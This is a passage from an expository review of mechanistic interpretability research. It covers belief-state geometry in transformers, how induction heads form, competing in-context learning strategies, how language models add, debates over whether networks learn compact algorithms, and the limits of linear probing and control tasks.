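| None | ⅓ | ⅓ | ⅓ | ½ | ½ |
| 1 | ⅓ | 0 | ⅔ | ⅔ | ⅔ |
| 1, 0 | ½ | ½ | 0 | ½ | ¼ |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | ½ | 1 |

In general, if η is the row of probabilities and T⁽ˣ⁾ is a table of the chances of emitting symbol x while moving from one state to another, the new belief is

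η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (sum of the entries of ηT⁽ˣ⁾)

The last two histories in the table give the same prediction for the next digit but different predictions for the one after. A network trained only to predict the next digit still has to distinguish them, or it will make worse predictions one step later. The rule is the same as for automata, except that the probabilities of future symbols replace future outputs.

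We can plot beliefs about three hidden states as points in a triangle, where each corner stands for certainty about one state. The example has only seven possible beliefs. But some other processes with three hidden states have infinitely many, so no finite automaton can track them exactly. In one of these, called Mess3, the beliefs form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales.

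Shai and colleagues trained a transformer on sequences from Mess3 and looked for this fractal in its residual stream. They used linear regression to predict the correct belief from the 64 activations at each position, and the predictions reproduced the fractal. It emerged gradually during training, and it also appeared when they fitted the regression to 20% of the data and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the predictions collapsed to the centre of the triangle, so the regression could not fit just any assignment of beliefs to inputs.

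Researchers used a second process to test whether transformers encode more than a prediction of the next symbol. The process emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if they differ. It has 36 belief states, many of which give the same prediction for the next bit. Distances between belief states explained 95% of the variation in distances between the transformer's representations of them, compared with 31% for distances between next-bit predictions. No single layer contained the whole pattern, so the researchers had to combine activations from all layers to recover it. The final layer only has to produce the next-bit prediction, so distinctions that matter only for later bits can disappear before that layer.

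The theory predicts what information a good predictor needs, but it doesn't fully determine how a network encodes that information. A hand-built transformer solves the three-bit task perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly, so the linear encoding seems to come from training rather than from the task. A good linear fit also doesn't show that the network has merged histories with the same belief, because their representations may still differ in directions that the regression ignores. The redundant states in the parity networks are an example.

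In *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025) found the same patterns in recurrent networks and transformers, but not in networks with random weights. They also tested processes that a short vector with a fixed update rule can generate but no hidden Markov model with finitely many states can. The rule for one of these processes comes from the mathematics of a single quantum bit. The trained networks' activations matched the short vectors, even though nothing in the networks is physically quantum. So the "belief" in these networks is best understood as a compact summary of the future, which needn't correspond to probabilities of hidden states.

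### How attention approximates the update

Each belief depends on the one before it, but a transformer processes all positions in parallel. The 2024 experiments didn't show how it computes the beliefs despite this. In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (2025), Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues worked out the procedure in a one-layer transformer trained on Mess3. Attention computes how each earlier symbol alone would change the belief about the current state, then adds up the changes.

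For the process that repeats a 0, a 1 and a random digit, the same formula gives the correct belief, (0, 0, 1), after the history 0, 1. After 1, 0, it gives (⅔, ⅔, −⅓) instead of (½, ½, 0), because both digits are evidence against Random and adding their separate effects subtracts too much from its probability.

In the trained transformer, the activations after attention formed a fractal that differed from the pattern of correct beliefs, as this formula predicts. The layer after attention then turned it into the correct pattern. The theory also predicted how quickly attention to earlier symbols should fade. In one version of Mess3, the attention weight falls by 45% with each step back, so a symbol five places back has about 5% of the weight of the current one.

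Deeper transformers could instead combine the updates in a branching tree, so that the number of layers needed grows only with the logarithm of the sequence's length. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) describes such a construction, which shows that suitable weights exist but not that training finds them.

### Several hidden variables at once

The number of combinations of hidden states grows quickly when a source has several independent parts. Five parts with three states each have 3⁵ = 243 combinations. A belief that assigns a probability to each combination needs 242 dimensions, because the last probability follows from the others. Tracking each part separately needs only two dimensions per part, or ten in total.

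In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) tested whether transformers represent several processes separately or jointly. They combined the outputs of five small processes into single tokens whose labels did not reveal the individual outputs. After training, 11 dimensions captured 95% of the variation in the transformer's activations, whereas a joint representation would have needed 135. The representations of the five processes occupied nearly perpendicular subspaces. Results were similar in larger transformers that had room for the joint representation.

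The output layer may partly explain this. When the parts are independent, the probability of a token is the product of five probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum of five terms. A transformer's output layer computes such sums easily from separate subspaces.

Shai and colleagues then replaced some tokens with random ones, which makes the correct beliefs about different parts depend on one another, so tracking each part separately loses information. Within hundreds of training steps, the transformers still went through a stage with about ten dimensions, and they added more only later, if the noise was strong enough. The researchers interpret this as a built-in bias toward dividing the world into parts. It might also happen because networks learn the strongest patterns first, if the dependencies between parts are weaker than the patterns within each part. Recurrent networks showed the effect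 too, but less clearly as they got wider.

### Belief states in language models

The theory is much harder to test on ordinary text because nobody knows the hidden states behind it. Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, generated text with a known hidden state. While a Gemma language model wrote the text, Jerpelea pushed its activations in one of eight unrelated directions. The active direction lasted about 20 tokens on average, then changed to one of its two neighbours on an imaginary ring. A small transformer trained from scratch on this text had to infer the direction from the words alone.

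A linear probe recovered the correct beliefs moderately well, with an R² of 0.49 (1 would be perfect). Its best guess matched the active direction 58% of the time, compared with 76% for an ideal observer who knew exactly how the text was generated. But a second transformer, trained on text in which the direction could jump anywhere, reached an R² of 0.41 on the same documents. Most of the score therefore comes from recognising the current direction, and information about the ring adds only a little. This gain seems real, because it disappeared on tokens before the first change of direction, where information about the ring can't help.

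Jerpelea also looked at how the transformer arranged the eight directions. The average activations for each direction fitted a circle better in the true order than in any of the other 2,519 possible orders. In the control models, the true order did not stand out. The circle explained 38% of the variation between the averages, compared with about 29% for a random arrangement, so the planted ring had only a modest effect on the geometry.

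In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave an existing model, Llama 3.2, long lists of random numbers. After about 100 numbers from a bell curve, the model's predictions matched the curve's mean and spread. Its activations for different means lay along a curved line. Moving the activations straight from the representation of a mean of 300 towards that of 700 made the predictions too spread out at the halfway point. Moving them along the curved line kept the spread closer to the right value.

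The researchers present this as a problem for linear accounts of representation. It is evidence against a single direction representing the mean, but it may be consistent with a linear code for beliefs about the mean. In such a code, the point halfway between certainty that the mean is 300 and certainty that it is 700 would represent a 50% chance of each. If the spread around each mean is 100, the combined prediction would have a mean of 500 and a spread of about 224.

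*Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (Levinson, 2026) describes a search for belief states in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, made without knowing what those states might represent. The search found 13 groups of features whose activations roughly filled a triangle or a similar shape with more corners. Such a shape can arise without any mixture of beliefs, so Levinson tested whether position within it predicted the next token better than the best single feature did. Five groups passed, either near the corners or in the interior, while three groups assembled at random failed in both regions.

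Only one of the five groups also worked well when Levinson used it to steer the model. Its corners seemed to correspond to the first, second and third person, but it passed the prediction test only near the corners, whereas a mixture of beliefs should matter most in the interior. Two other groups passed both prediction tests, but their corners could not be described clearly enough for the steering test.

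## Which algorithms language models learn

There is no exact rule for continuing ordinary text, as there is for modular addition and parity, so researchers have looked for narrower procedures inside language models. The one they understand best is a copying rule, in which the model finds the previous occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it.

### Induction heads

Suppose a story mentions someone called Orla Venn and later says "Orla" again. If each name is one token, the rule predicts "Venn", even if the two names never appeared together in the training data. An induction head is the mechanism that carries out this rule. Despite its name, it needs two attention heads in different layers. Reddy (2024), in *The Mechanistic Basis of Data Dependence and Abrupt Learning*, divides its work into four operations:

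1. At "Venn", a head in an earlier layer attends to the token just before it, "Orla".
2. This head copies "Orla" into a separate set of directions at the position of "Venn". Reddy calls these directions a buffer.
3. When "Orla" appears again, a head in a later layer looks for positions with "Orla" in their buffer and finds "Venn".
4. The later head copies "Venn" to the current position, which makes it the likely next token.

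The search in the third step works only if an earlier layer has recorded what came before "Venn". This is why *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) found no induction heads in single-layer models. In larger models, it also found heads that match several preceding tokens loosely instead of one token exactly.

Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads are the main source of in-context learning, a model's ability to use information in its prompt without changing its weights. They measured this ability by how much better a model predicts tokens late in a text than early ones. They found that models acquire most of it in a short period of training, which is also when induction heads form. When they changed the architecture so that the heads formed at a different time, the ability appeared at that time too.

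Researchers have also tested the proposal by disabling the heads. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance on an artificial prediction task when they lost all their induction heads. A model with 3 billion parameters got much worse but stayed above chance. Disabling the same number of other heads made little difference.

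However, copying can't explain all in-context learning. After "France: Paris, Japan: Tokyo, Peru:", the correct next word is "Lima", which isn't in the prompt. Yin and Steinhardt found in 2025 that a different set of heads, called function vector heads, handles tasks like this one, where the prompt gives a few examples. The disagreement is partly about how to measure in-context learning, since a model could lose much of its advantage in predicting late tokens over early ones and still be able to name capitals.

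### When induction heads form

Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, trained language models with different batch sizes (the number of sequences in each training step) and context sizes (the number of tokens in each sequence). The heads appeared after about

steps = 574,000 / (batch size^0.37 × context size^0.62)

With 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens per step, the formula gives about 2,800 steps, or 46 million tokens. With 512 such sequences per step, it gives about 780 steps but 407 million tokens. The formula held for models from 50 million to 7 billion parameters, and model size made no significant difference.

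The correlation of 0.986 between the predicted and observed numbers of tokens overstates how well the formula works. The number of tokens is the number of steps times the tokens per step. Tokens per step ranged from about 500 to 2 million and entered both the prediction and the observation, so the two would have been strongly correlated even if the formula predicted the steps poorly. Repeating six of the settings with three random starts gave similar times, which is better evidence.

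For induction heads to form, the text must also contain enough repetition. None formed when the context was 16 tokens or shorter. When Aoyama and colleagues kept the context size fixed and selected text with fewer repeated pairs of tokens, the heads started to form at about the same time but developed more slowly and ended up weaker.

*Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) found no sign that induction heads form suddenly because the model has just been trained on especially useful examples. The examples with the most influence on an induction head were spread evenly over training, and influential examples from any stage helped when researchers moved them into the period when the head forms. The head kept developing even when they hid 95% of the examples in that period.

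### How training builds both parts

Like the carry in column addition, an induction head needs two parts that are useless without each other. An earlier layer stores the previous token, and a later layer reads it. Gradient descent can build both parts only if each one helps at least slightly before the other is finished.

Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, showed where this initial help comes from. Their simplified transformer reads N pairs of items and labels, then has to give the label of one of the items. They proved that, if all weights start at zero and the data have no preferred directions, training can change the weights in only 19 independent ways, however large the network is. In their experiments, just three of these mattered, and they formed in a fixed order:

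- The output layer learns to pass on labels. Untrained attention averages everything in the context, including the right label, so this already reduces the loss.
- The second attention layer learns to match the query to the buffers. Each buffer holds an average of all the tokens so far, and an item has its largest share at its own label. For example, the first item makes up half of the average at its own label and a quarter at the next label.
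- The first attention layer learns to attend to the previous token. By now the rest of the mechanism works, so the slope of the loss is steep and this part forms quickly.

Training builds the mechanism from the output back to the input. This is possible because untrained attention already performs each step, though very poorly. Muşat and colleagues proved that the steps form in this order in a network where only these three quantities can change.

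Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, found a similar weak signal in a different task. They generated sequences from random Markov chains. In these sequences, the state before the current one is slightly more likely than average to come next, so training weakly pushes the first layer to attend to the previous position. To test this explanation, they replaced the second-to-last state with a random one. Attention to the previous position should then grow in proportion to the square of training time instead of linearly, and it did. A theory of how algorithms form needs tests like this one, which use the proposed cause to predict a quantity inside the network.

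Nichani, Damian and Lee (2024), in *How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent*, proved a more general result for sequences in which each token depends on at most one earlier token, not necessarily the previous one. The gradient of the loss with respect to the first attention layer measures how much information each pair of positions shares. A token shares the most information with the token it directly depends on, because information can only be lost through intermediate steps, so the first layer learns to attend to that token. If that token is always the previous one, the model learns an induction head. The proof relies on training the layers in stages, which ordinary training doesn't do.

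These theories explain why the heads form and why they seem to appear suddenly, but they don't predict when they will form in a language model. In Muşat and colleagues' task, the time needed grows with the square of the context length. For Markov chains, Gibson and colleagues derive a time that grows slightly more slowly than the context length. In ordinary language models, the heads form in fewer steps when contexts are longer, probably because a longer stretch of ordinary text contains more repetitions to learn from, whereas extra pairs in the artificial task only dilute the one that matters.

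### Recognising a known source or inferring a new one

Copying from the prompt competes with using what the weights already store. Suppose a model has trained on draws from two urns, one with 90% red balls and one with 10%, and its prompt now contains the draws red, red, blue. If the balls must come from one of those two urns, there is a 90% chance that it is the mostly red one, and the next ball is red with probability 0.82. If the urn could contain any proportion of red balls, with every proportion equally likely beforehand, the probability is 0.6. The first assumption gives better predictions for the two training urns, and the second for most new ones.

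Gibson and colleagues studied this competition in a two-layer transformer trained on K Markov chains with ten states each. It could use four strategies, which *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning* (2024) had already identified in this kind of task:

| | Using single states | Using pairs of neighbouring states |
|---|---|---|
| Infer from this sequence | Predict the states that have been common so far | Predict what has usually followed the current state |
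| Recognise a training chain | Identify the chain by its common states | Identify the chain by its common pairs |

Inferring from pairs requires an induction head that averages over all earlier matches. To recognise a chain, the transformer uses a different circuit that encodes each pair of neighbouring states, averages the codes over the whole sequence and uses the average to look up how the chain behaves. When Gibson and colleagues replaced this average with one from another chain's sequence, the transformer's predictions followed the other chain.

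Every network began by predicting common states. What happened next depended on the number of chains:

- With fewer than about 94, the network learned to recognise the training chains and never formed an induction head.
- With between 94 and about 7,000, it suddenly formed an induction head, then gradually replaced it by memorising the chains.
- With more than about 7,000, it should keep the induction head however long training lasts.

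The researchers estimated the upper threshold from how the time before memorisation grows with the number of chains, because checking it directly would require training a network forever. They suggest that above this threshold the network can't store and retrieve the chains reliably.

Networks trained on several hundred chains do eventually memorise them, so limited storage can't explain the lower threshold. Nguyen and Reddy (2024), in *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization*, proposed that in such cases the outcome depends on which strategy the network learns faster. Gibson and colleagues describe how a small lead grows. If one circuit contributes 90% of the network's prediction and another contributes 10%, the first also gets most of the training signal, and the second hardly improves.

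Experiments tested this explanation by changing the speeds. Slowing only the induction circuit roughly doubled the threshold, and helping memorisation by telling the network which chain it was reading raised the threshold tenfold. Among 64 networks that were trained on 94 chains and differed only in their random starting weights, some formed an induction head early and others never did. Near the threshold, therefore, the starting weights determined which algorithm a network learned.

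Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, explain the same kinds of transition without looking inside the network. They treat its predictions as a weighted average of the predictions that memorising and inferring would each produce. The weights depend on how well each strategy fits the training data and how complex it is. Memorising fits better but is more complex, so it gets the larger weight only after more training. With three fitted constants, this account predicted transformers' outputs almost perfectly on three tasks, including under conditions the researchers hadn't used for fitting.

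The trade-off between fit and complexity also predicts that the switch from inferring to memorising should come disproportionately later as the number of tasks grows, and experiments confirmed this. For example, if doubling the number of urns doubles the complexity of memorising them and halves the advantage of doing so, the switch takes four times as long. But the trade-off predicts the same algorithm for every random start, so it can't by itself explain why networks trained on the same 94 chains learned different ones. It seems better at explaining the slow change from inferring to memorising, while the race between circuits seems better at explaining which algorithm a network learns first.

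The data can also determine whether a strategy lasts. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) found that in-context learning no longer faded when the example in the context was identical to the one in the question, rather than a different example of the same class. In *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026), a network trained on 10 tasks got worse on new tasks as training continued, while one trained on 100 kept improving. The mathematics matched the simulations for both networks.

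Ordinary text probably favours having both strategies. Reddy trained networks to label items either from memory or from labelled examples in the context. When all classes were about equally common, one strategy tended to displace the other. When a few classes were very common and many were rare, as words are in language, the networks memorised the common classes and used the context for the rest. We should therefore expect language models to have both stored facts about Paris and a copying rule for Orla Venn. The thresholds are much harder to determine, because nobody knows how to count the separate tasks in a large body of text.

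### How language models add

Column addition is the procedure people usually write down, so training text contains many descriptions of it. But studies have found other methods in language models that answer without writing out intermediate steps.

In 2025 Kantamneni and Tegmark studied how three open models, GPT-J, Pythia and Llama 3.1, add numbers below 100. They found that the models represent a number partly as a position along a line and partly as angles on circles with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. Together these form a kind of helix. On the circle with period 10, numbers with the same last digit share a point. To add 36 and 59, a model could add their angles on this circle, 216° and 324°, to get 540°, or 180° after subtracting a full turn, which is the position of 5, the last digit of 95. The line and the circle with period 100 represent the size of the sum.

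Kantamneni and Tegmark concluded that the models use a version of the clock algorithm from modular addition. Replacing activations with points on the fitted helix preserved much of the models' performance, so the models use this helical representation. The experiments give less clear evidence of how the middle layers combine two helices into a third.

The same year, Nikankin and colleagues argued instead that GPT-J, Pythia and two Llama 3 models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", neither following one general algorithm nor simply storing the answers. They found that about 1.5% of the neurons in each layer were enough for most of the arithmetic. Each of these neurons responded to a simple pattern and raised the scores of certain answers. One might favour sums between 90 and 100, for example, and another sums that end in 5. No single neuron computes 36 + 59, but more of them support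 95 than any other answer. In Pythia, the heuristics were already the main mechanism early in training.

Lindsey and colleagues, also in 2025, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, using attribution graphs, which approximate the steps a model takes from a prompt to an answer. They found two parallel paths, one that estimates the rough size of the sum and another that works out from 6 and 9 that the last digit is 5. Together these are enough to determine the sum, because any ten consecutive numbers include only one that ends in 5. But when asked how it got the answer, the model described adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. It had presumably learned that explanation from text written by people, while training on predictions shaped the method it actually used. A model's account of its own method is therefore poor evidence of the algorithm it uses.

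These findings conflict less than they seem to. The circle with period 10 encodes a number's last digit, and the line encodes its rough size. A neuron that responds to part of the range of one of these codes would look like a heuristic. The groups may have described the same kind of computation at different levels, through its code, its neurons and its paths.

Researchers still disagree about whether language models add angles with a general operation or use a collection of rules that covers the cases seen in training. One test would be to move the representation of 6 halfway towards 7 on the circle. If the model adds angles, the representation of the sum should also move by half a step. If it looks up pairs of digits, that representation should stay where it is and then jump. Feucht and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 uses the same 28 neurons to add numbers, months and hours, so any rules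 it uses aren't tied to one kind of question.

All these models date from 2024 or earlier. Newer models often write out their working before they answer, which puts part of the algorithm in the text. A model could do column addition in its written working and still use approximate size and last digits to compute each small sum.

### Whether there are compact algorithms to find

Eberle and colleagues list other operations that researchers have found in language models, such as detecting duplicate tokens and suppressing copies. They describe the findings as fragmented, with no theory of how the operations combine. People draw very different conclusions from these findings.

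Some interpretability researchers think that deep learning works because it is an approximate form of program synthesis, a search for short programs that explain the data. The ideal version is Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in the 1960s. It considers every program that could have produced the data and halves a program's starting weight for each extra bit of length, so a program ten bits shorter than another starts with 1,024 times the weight. No computer can do this exactly, but the hypothesis is that gradient descent finds similar programs by a different method.

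The evidence that neural networks learn short programs comes from the Fourier algorithm, induction heads and image classifiers. In 2020 Olah and colleagues found that one classifier detects cars by combining detectors for wheels, windows and car bodies. It uses many of its simpler detectors for other objects too, as programs reuse parts. But researchers mostly publish the mechanisms they managed to understand, often in tasks they chose because a short algorithm exists. Supporters of the hypothesis accept that they can't yet explain how gradient descent, which follows only local slopes, would find short programs.

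In the Markov chain experiments, an induction head needs the same program for any number of chains, whereas memorising needs more storage for each one. A preference for short programs would therefore explain why networks trained on many chains infer instead of memorising. They could still memorise later, because the longer program fits the training data better. However, the preference wouldn't explain why random starting weights decide the outcome at 94 chains. Arithmetic is also a problem for the hypothesis, since a program for column addition is probably shorter than a large collection of heuristics. Supporters could reply that column addition is hard to fit into a few layers, but then they need a measure of length that takes the architecture into account. The hypothesis would gain a lot of support if someone fixed such a measure in advance and used it to correctly predict which of several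 algorithms a network would learn.

The physicist Stephen Wolfram argues nearly the opposite in *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning*. He thinks training usually finds a complicated computation that happens to give the right results, with no mechanism a person could identify. His evidence comes from grids of cells in which each cell follows one of two simple rules. He changed the rule of one random cell at a time and kept any change that didn't make the result worse. In one experiment, the goal was a pattern that survives for exactly 50 steps. Different runs found different solutions, and most of them looked like complicated behaviour that happened to last 50 steps. A person could build a simple solution by putting one cell with the second rule in the right place, but the random search normally didn't find it.

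Wolfram connects this to computational irreducibility, the idea that for many processes there is no quicker way to find out what they do than to run them. He expects people to explain limited parts of trained networks, but not to develop a general science of machine learning.

The experiments show that a search can succeed without producing anything understandable. They may not apply to neural networks, because the search had no preference for simple solutions. Weight decay and small starting weights give gradient descent such a preference in several cases researchers can analyse. It is also hard to rule out a mechanism just by looking at a system. The modular addition network looked just as obscure until Nanda and colleagues examined its frequencies.

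Wolfram's view would have better support if methods that reliably recover known algorithms from test networks found none in language models. If descriptions of a model also kept growing in proportion to the behaviour they covered, and no rule accounted for many cases at once, that would suggest there was little to compress.

Simon and colleagues' theory would describe aggregate quantities, which can follow simple laws even if the computation inside each network is hopelessly complicated. The theory therefore doesn't require every network to contain a compact algorithm. They also point to regularities that would be surprising if each training run found an unrelated computation. For example, image generators with different architectures produce nearly identical pictures when they start from the same random noise. This shows that the generators learned nearly the same function, though they may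 compute it differently.

Simon and colleagues' best practical example concerns the learning rate. With standard settings, the best learning rate changes as a network gets wider, so engineers would have to search for it again for each large model. Theorists worked out how to scale the weights and learning rates so that features change by a similar amount at any width. Engineers can then find a good learning rate on a small model and use it on a much larger one. Simon and colleagues acknowledge that the theory describes the limit of very wide networks and doesn't fully explain why the method works so well at practical sizes.

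Critics of this programme mainly doubt that it is useful. They argue that most of its results explain facts people already knew, and that engineers could have found the scaling rules by experiment or with much simpler mathematics. A theory of aggregates also wouldn't reveal which algorithm a particular model has learned, so nobody could use it alone to audit that model. Others think the programme studies the wrong thing, because what a language model learns depends mainly on the structure of its data.

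Simon and colleagues had anticipated several objections of this kind. They reply to the objection that large models are too complicated by saying that theories of small parts can be useful before anyone has a theory of the whole. They agree that a theory of data is necessary but think it must be combined with a theory of how networks learn from data. To the objection that AI may understand itself before people understand it, they answer that people who oversee AI systems will still need a theory they can read. They largely agree with the critics about auditing, since they leave identifying algorithms to interpretability research.

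Induction heads would be a good test of whether the theory can predict new results as well as explain known ones. Aoyama and colleagues found the exponents 0.37 and 0.62 by fitting a formula to finished training runs. A theory that derived these exponents from the statistics of text, and then predicted how they change for other data, such as computer code, would connect an aggregate law to how a particular algorithm forms.

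## Why reading internals takes more assumptions than observing outputs

Anyone can check that a language model gives 95 for 36 + 59, but researchers still disagree about how models compute the sum, even though they can inspect every activation. The output is in a vocabulary that people fixed in advance, and they can compare it with a known answer. Activations come with no such vocabulary or known answer. On the input (3, 4), the three small adding networks had hidden activations of (3, 4), (10, 11) and (7, 4). We know that the second pair is 2a + b and a + 2b, and that the third is a + b and b, because we built the networks, but we couldn't have determined this from these numbers alone.

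To read a trained network, researchers have to guess which properties it encodes and in what form, usually without a correct reading to check against. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) mentions an example from models trained on the board game Othello. Probes gave different results depending on whether researchers described the discs by colour or by whether they belonged to the player about to move, even though both descriptions contain the same information.

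Drawing conclusions from outputs also takes assumptions, because a test covers only some inputs. Sharkey and colleagues cite image classifiers that identified fish partly by the fingers of the people holding them. Such a classifier can score well on anglers' photographs but fail on a photograph of a fish in the water. Correct outputs also don't determine which algorithm a network uses, as the adding networks show.

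Well-chosen behavioural tests can still narrow down which algorithm a network uses. Williams and colleagues recommend examining edge cases and patterns of error, which can be characteristic of particular algorithms. In modular addition, for example, the pattern of scores for correct answers distinguished networks using the "pizza" algorithm from those using the "clock" algorithm.

### Predicting orbits without Newton's laws

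Vafa and colleagues asked whether a network that predicts planets' positions has learned the physics behind them. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions for new systems had an R² above 0.9999, and it could continue orbits accurately for a long time.

By Newton's law of gravitation, the force between a planet and its sun is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses and r is the distance between them. If the network predicted orbits by keeping track of masses, relative positions and velocities, a little further training should teach it to output the force. After fine-tuning on 1% of the true forces in our solar system, the network predicted the rest poorly.

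They then fine-tuned it to predict the size of the force in 10,000 solar systems and used symbolic regression, an automatic search for formulas, to describe its predictions. The search found a different law for each of five samples. One law made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. For a model given the true masses, positions and velocities, the search found the correct law every time.

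The network's nearly perfect outputs on one task therefore didn't show that it had learned Newtonian mechanics. The evidence that it hadn't also came from outputs, after fine-tuning on a new task. This kind of test doesn't require guessing how the network encodes its variables. But like Morrison's learning-speed criterion, it measures what the network learns easily, so a network could contain the right variables and still fail.

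In Othello, for example, Vafa and colleagues gave each board position a random label, fine-tuned networks on a few labelled games and checked how the networks labelled others. Networks tended to give the same label to different boards that allow the same next moves. This might mean that they don't represent the full board, or that fine-tuning picks up the information about the next move first. The second explanation is plausible because, as with belief states, a good predictor has to distinguish boards that lead to different moves later.

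In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) investigated what an orbit-predicting network learns instead. One problem was the input format. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and made each bin a separate token, so the network had to learn which bins were neighbours, and it did so only roughly. The best linear map from its token vectors to the true coordinates had an R² of 0.86, and this imprecision makes it hard for the network to compute accurate distances.

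Liu and colleagues gave new transformers continuous coordinates and varied how many past positions they could see. They then used linear probes to look for the force and for the dimensions of the orbit's ellipse:

| Positions visible | R² for the force | R² for the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

With 100 positions, the transformer seems to fit an ellipse and continue it, as the astronomer Johannes Kepler might have done. With two, it can't do this and needs something like the force, because

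next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

The transformers given more positions predicted orbits more accurately, but their internals were less Newtonian. The conclusion about their internals depends on treating an R² of 0.999 as a sign that the network uses a quantity and 0.9 as a sign that it doesn't. The force and the ellipse both depend on the same orbit, so a probe will partly recover either one from any network that predicts well.

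### What a linear probe can find

We can work out exactly what a probe's success means in a small case. Suppose a and b are each 0 or 1, and we want to know whether a layer encodes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. If the layer's activations are just (a, b), a linear probe gives each input a score by taking a weighted sum, and answers 1 when the score is above a threshold. Whatever the weights,

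score(1, 0) + score(0, 1) = score(0, 0) + score(1, 1)

To compute the XOR of a and b correctly in all four cases, a linear probe that reads only a and b would need to score (0,1) and (1,0) above its threshold and (0,0) and (1,1) below it. This is impossible because the two pairs of scores have the same sum, so the probe gets at most three cases right. If the layer has another unit that computes ab, the probe can use a + b − 2ab, which equals XOR.

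A network with this extra unit has not necessarily learned XOR. Suppose we replace the unit with one whose weights we picked arbitrarily. Its activation, h, is 0.7a + 0.4b − 0.5, or zero if that is negative.

| a, b | h | 2a + b − 5h |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0.2 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0.6 | 0 |

The probe 2a + b − 5h also equals XOR exactly, although h is untrained. Almost any such unit works if it is active for some of the four inputs and inactive for others, and a wide layer of random units contains many that do. With h, a linear probe can recover any of the 16 possible yes-or-no properties of a and b, so we learn nothing specific to XOR from its success.

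Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) show in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* that the same happens with continuous quantities. They scrambled two numbers through fixed random waves, fed the result to small networks and tried to recover the numbers with a linear probe. When the networks were about 100 units wide, the probe worked as well on untrained networks as on trained ones.

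They propose stricter tests. One reverses the probe, predicting the activations from the quantity, and measures how much of their variation the quantity explains. XOR explains less than 2% of the variation in (a, b, h), even though a probe recovers it perfectly. In the simulation, the two numbers explained about 20% of the variation in wide untrained networks, 78% in trained ones and 99% in networks trained with strong weight decay. Another fits the probe under one condition and tries it under another, such as a different drawing style. Six pretrained image models did better on these tests than a random network would, but fell well short of the ideal.

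The reverse test requires the quantity to dominate the activations and to be encoded linearly. A network that accurately encodes a quantity along a curve, as Claude 3.5 Haiku does with character counts, can therefore score low.

A property can therefore be decodable even if the network never learned it. It can also be decodable without the network using it, as when we recovered a from 2a + b and a + 2b. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), a study of models that control robots, separates three claims that people often conflate. The weakest is that a probe works on new examples of the same kind. A stronger claim is that the same probe still works when researchers change the inputs systematically. The third is that the model uses the signal, which neither of the first two results shows. To test it, researchers must change the signal and observe what the model does.

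A failed linear probe doesn't prove that the information is absent either, as *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) points out. It cites a non-linear probe that recovered sentence structure more accurately than comparable linear probes in several languages. But a more powerful probe, like a more powerful alignment map, can compute the answer itself instead of finding it in the activations. For example, a small neural network could learn to compute XOR perfectly from the activations (a, b).

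Probes can also confuse two properties. *Compressed Computation* (2025) reports an observation by Marks that language models often contain directions for the XOR of two features, *a* and *b*. If a researcher trains a probe for *a* using only examples where *b* is 0, *a* and the XOR always agree, so the probe might learn either. A probe that learned the XOR would be wrong whenever *b* is 1. In practice such probes often still read *a* correctly when *b* is 1, and *Compressed Computation* suggests that they do so because reading the XOR needs larger weights, which most probe training discourages. This fits our example, where the sum of squared weights is 1 for reading *a* and 30 for reading the XOR.

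### Control tasks

The best-known check on probes comes from Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They worked on parts of speech, where a probe has to label each word in a sentence as a noun, a verb and so on. A probe with enough capacity could simply memorise that "walk" is usually a verb. To measure this, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random label, used it wherever the word appeared and trained the same kind of probe on these labels. The difference between the two results is the probe's selectivity:

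selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

If a probe scores 95% on real labels and 90% on random ones, its selectivity is only 5 points, and its high accuracy is weak evidence about the network. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than small neural network probes with similar accuracy.

Researchers soon found problems with the control. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objected that "love" can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence, but has only one label in the control task. The best strategy for the control task is pure memorisation, so it is a poor match for the real task. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that works through prompts and found that it scored 74% on random labels, about 20 points lower than on real ones. This made it look like the least selective probe, though the paper's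 other results suggested the opposite. The random labels depend on the word, which representations usually identify, so representations usually contain information about the labels that the control assumes they lack.

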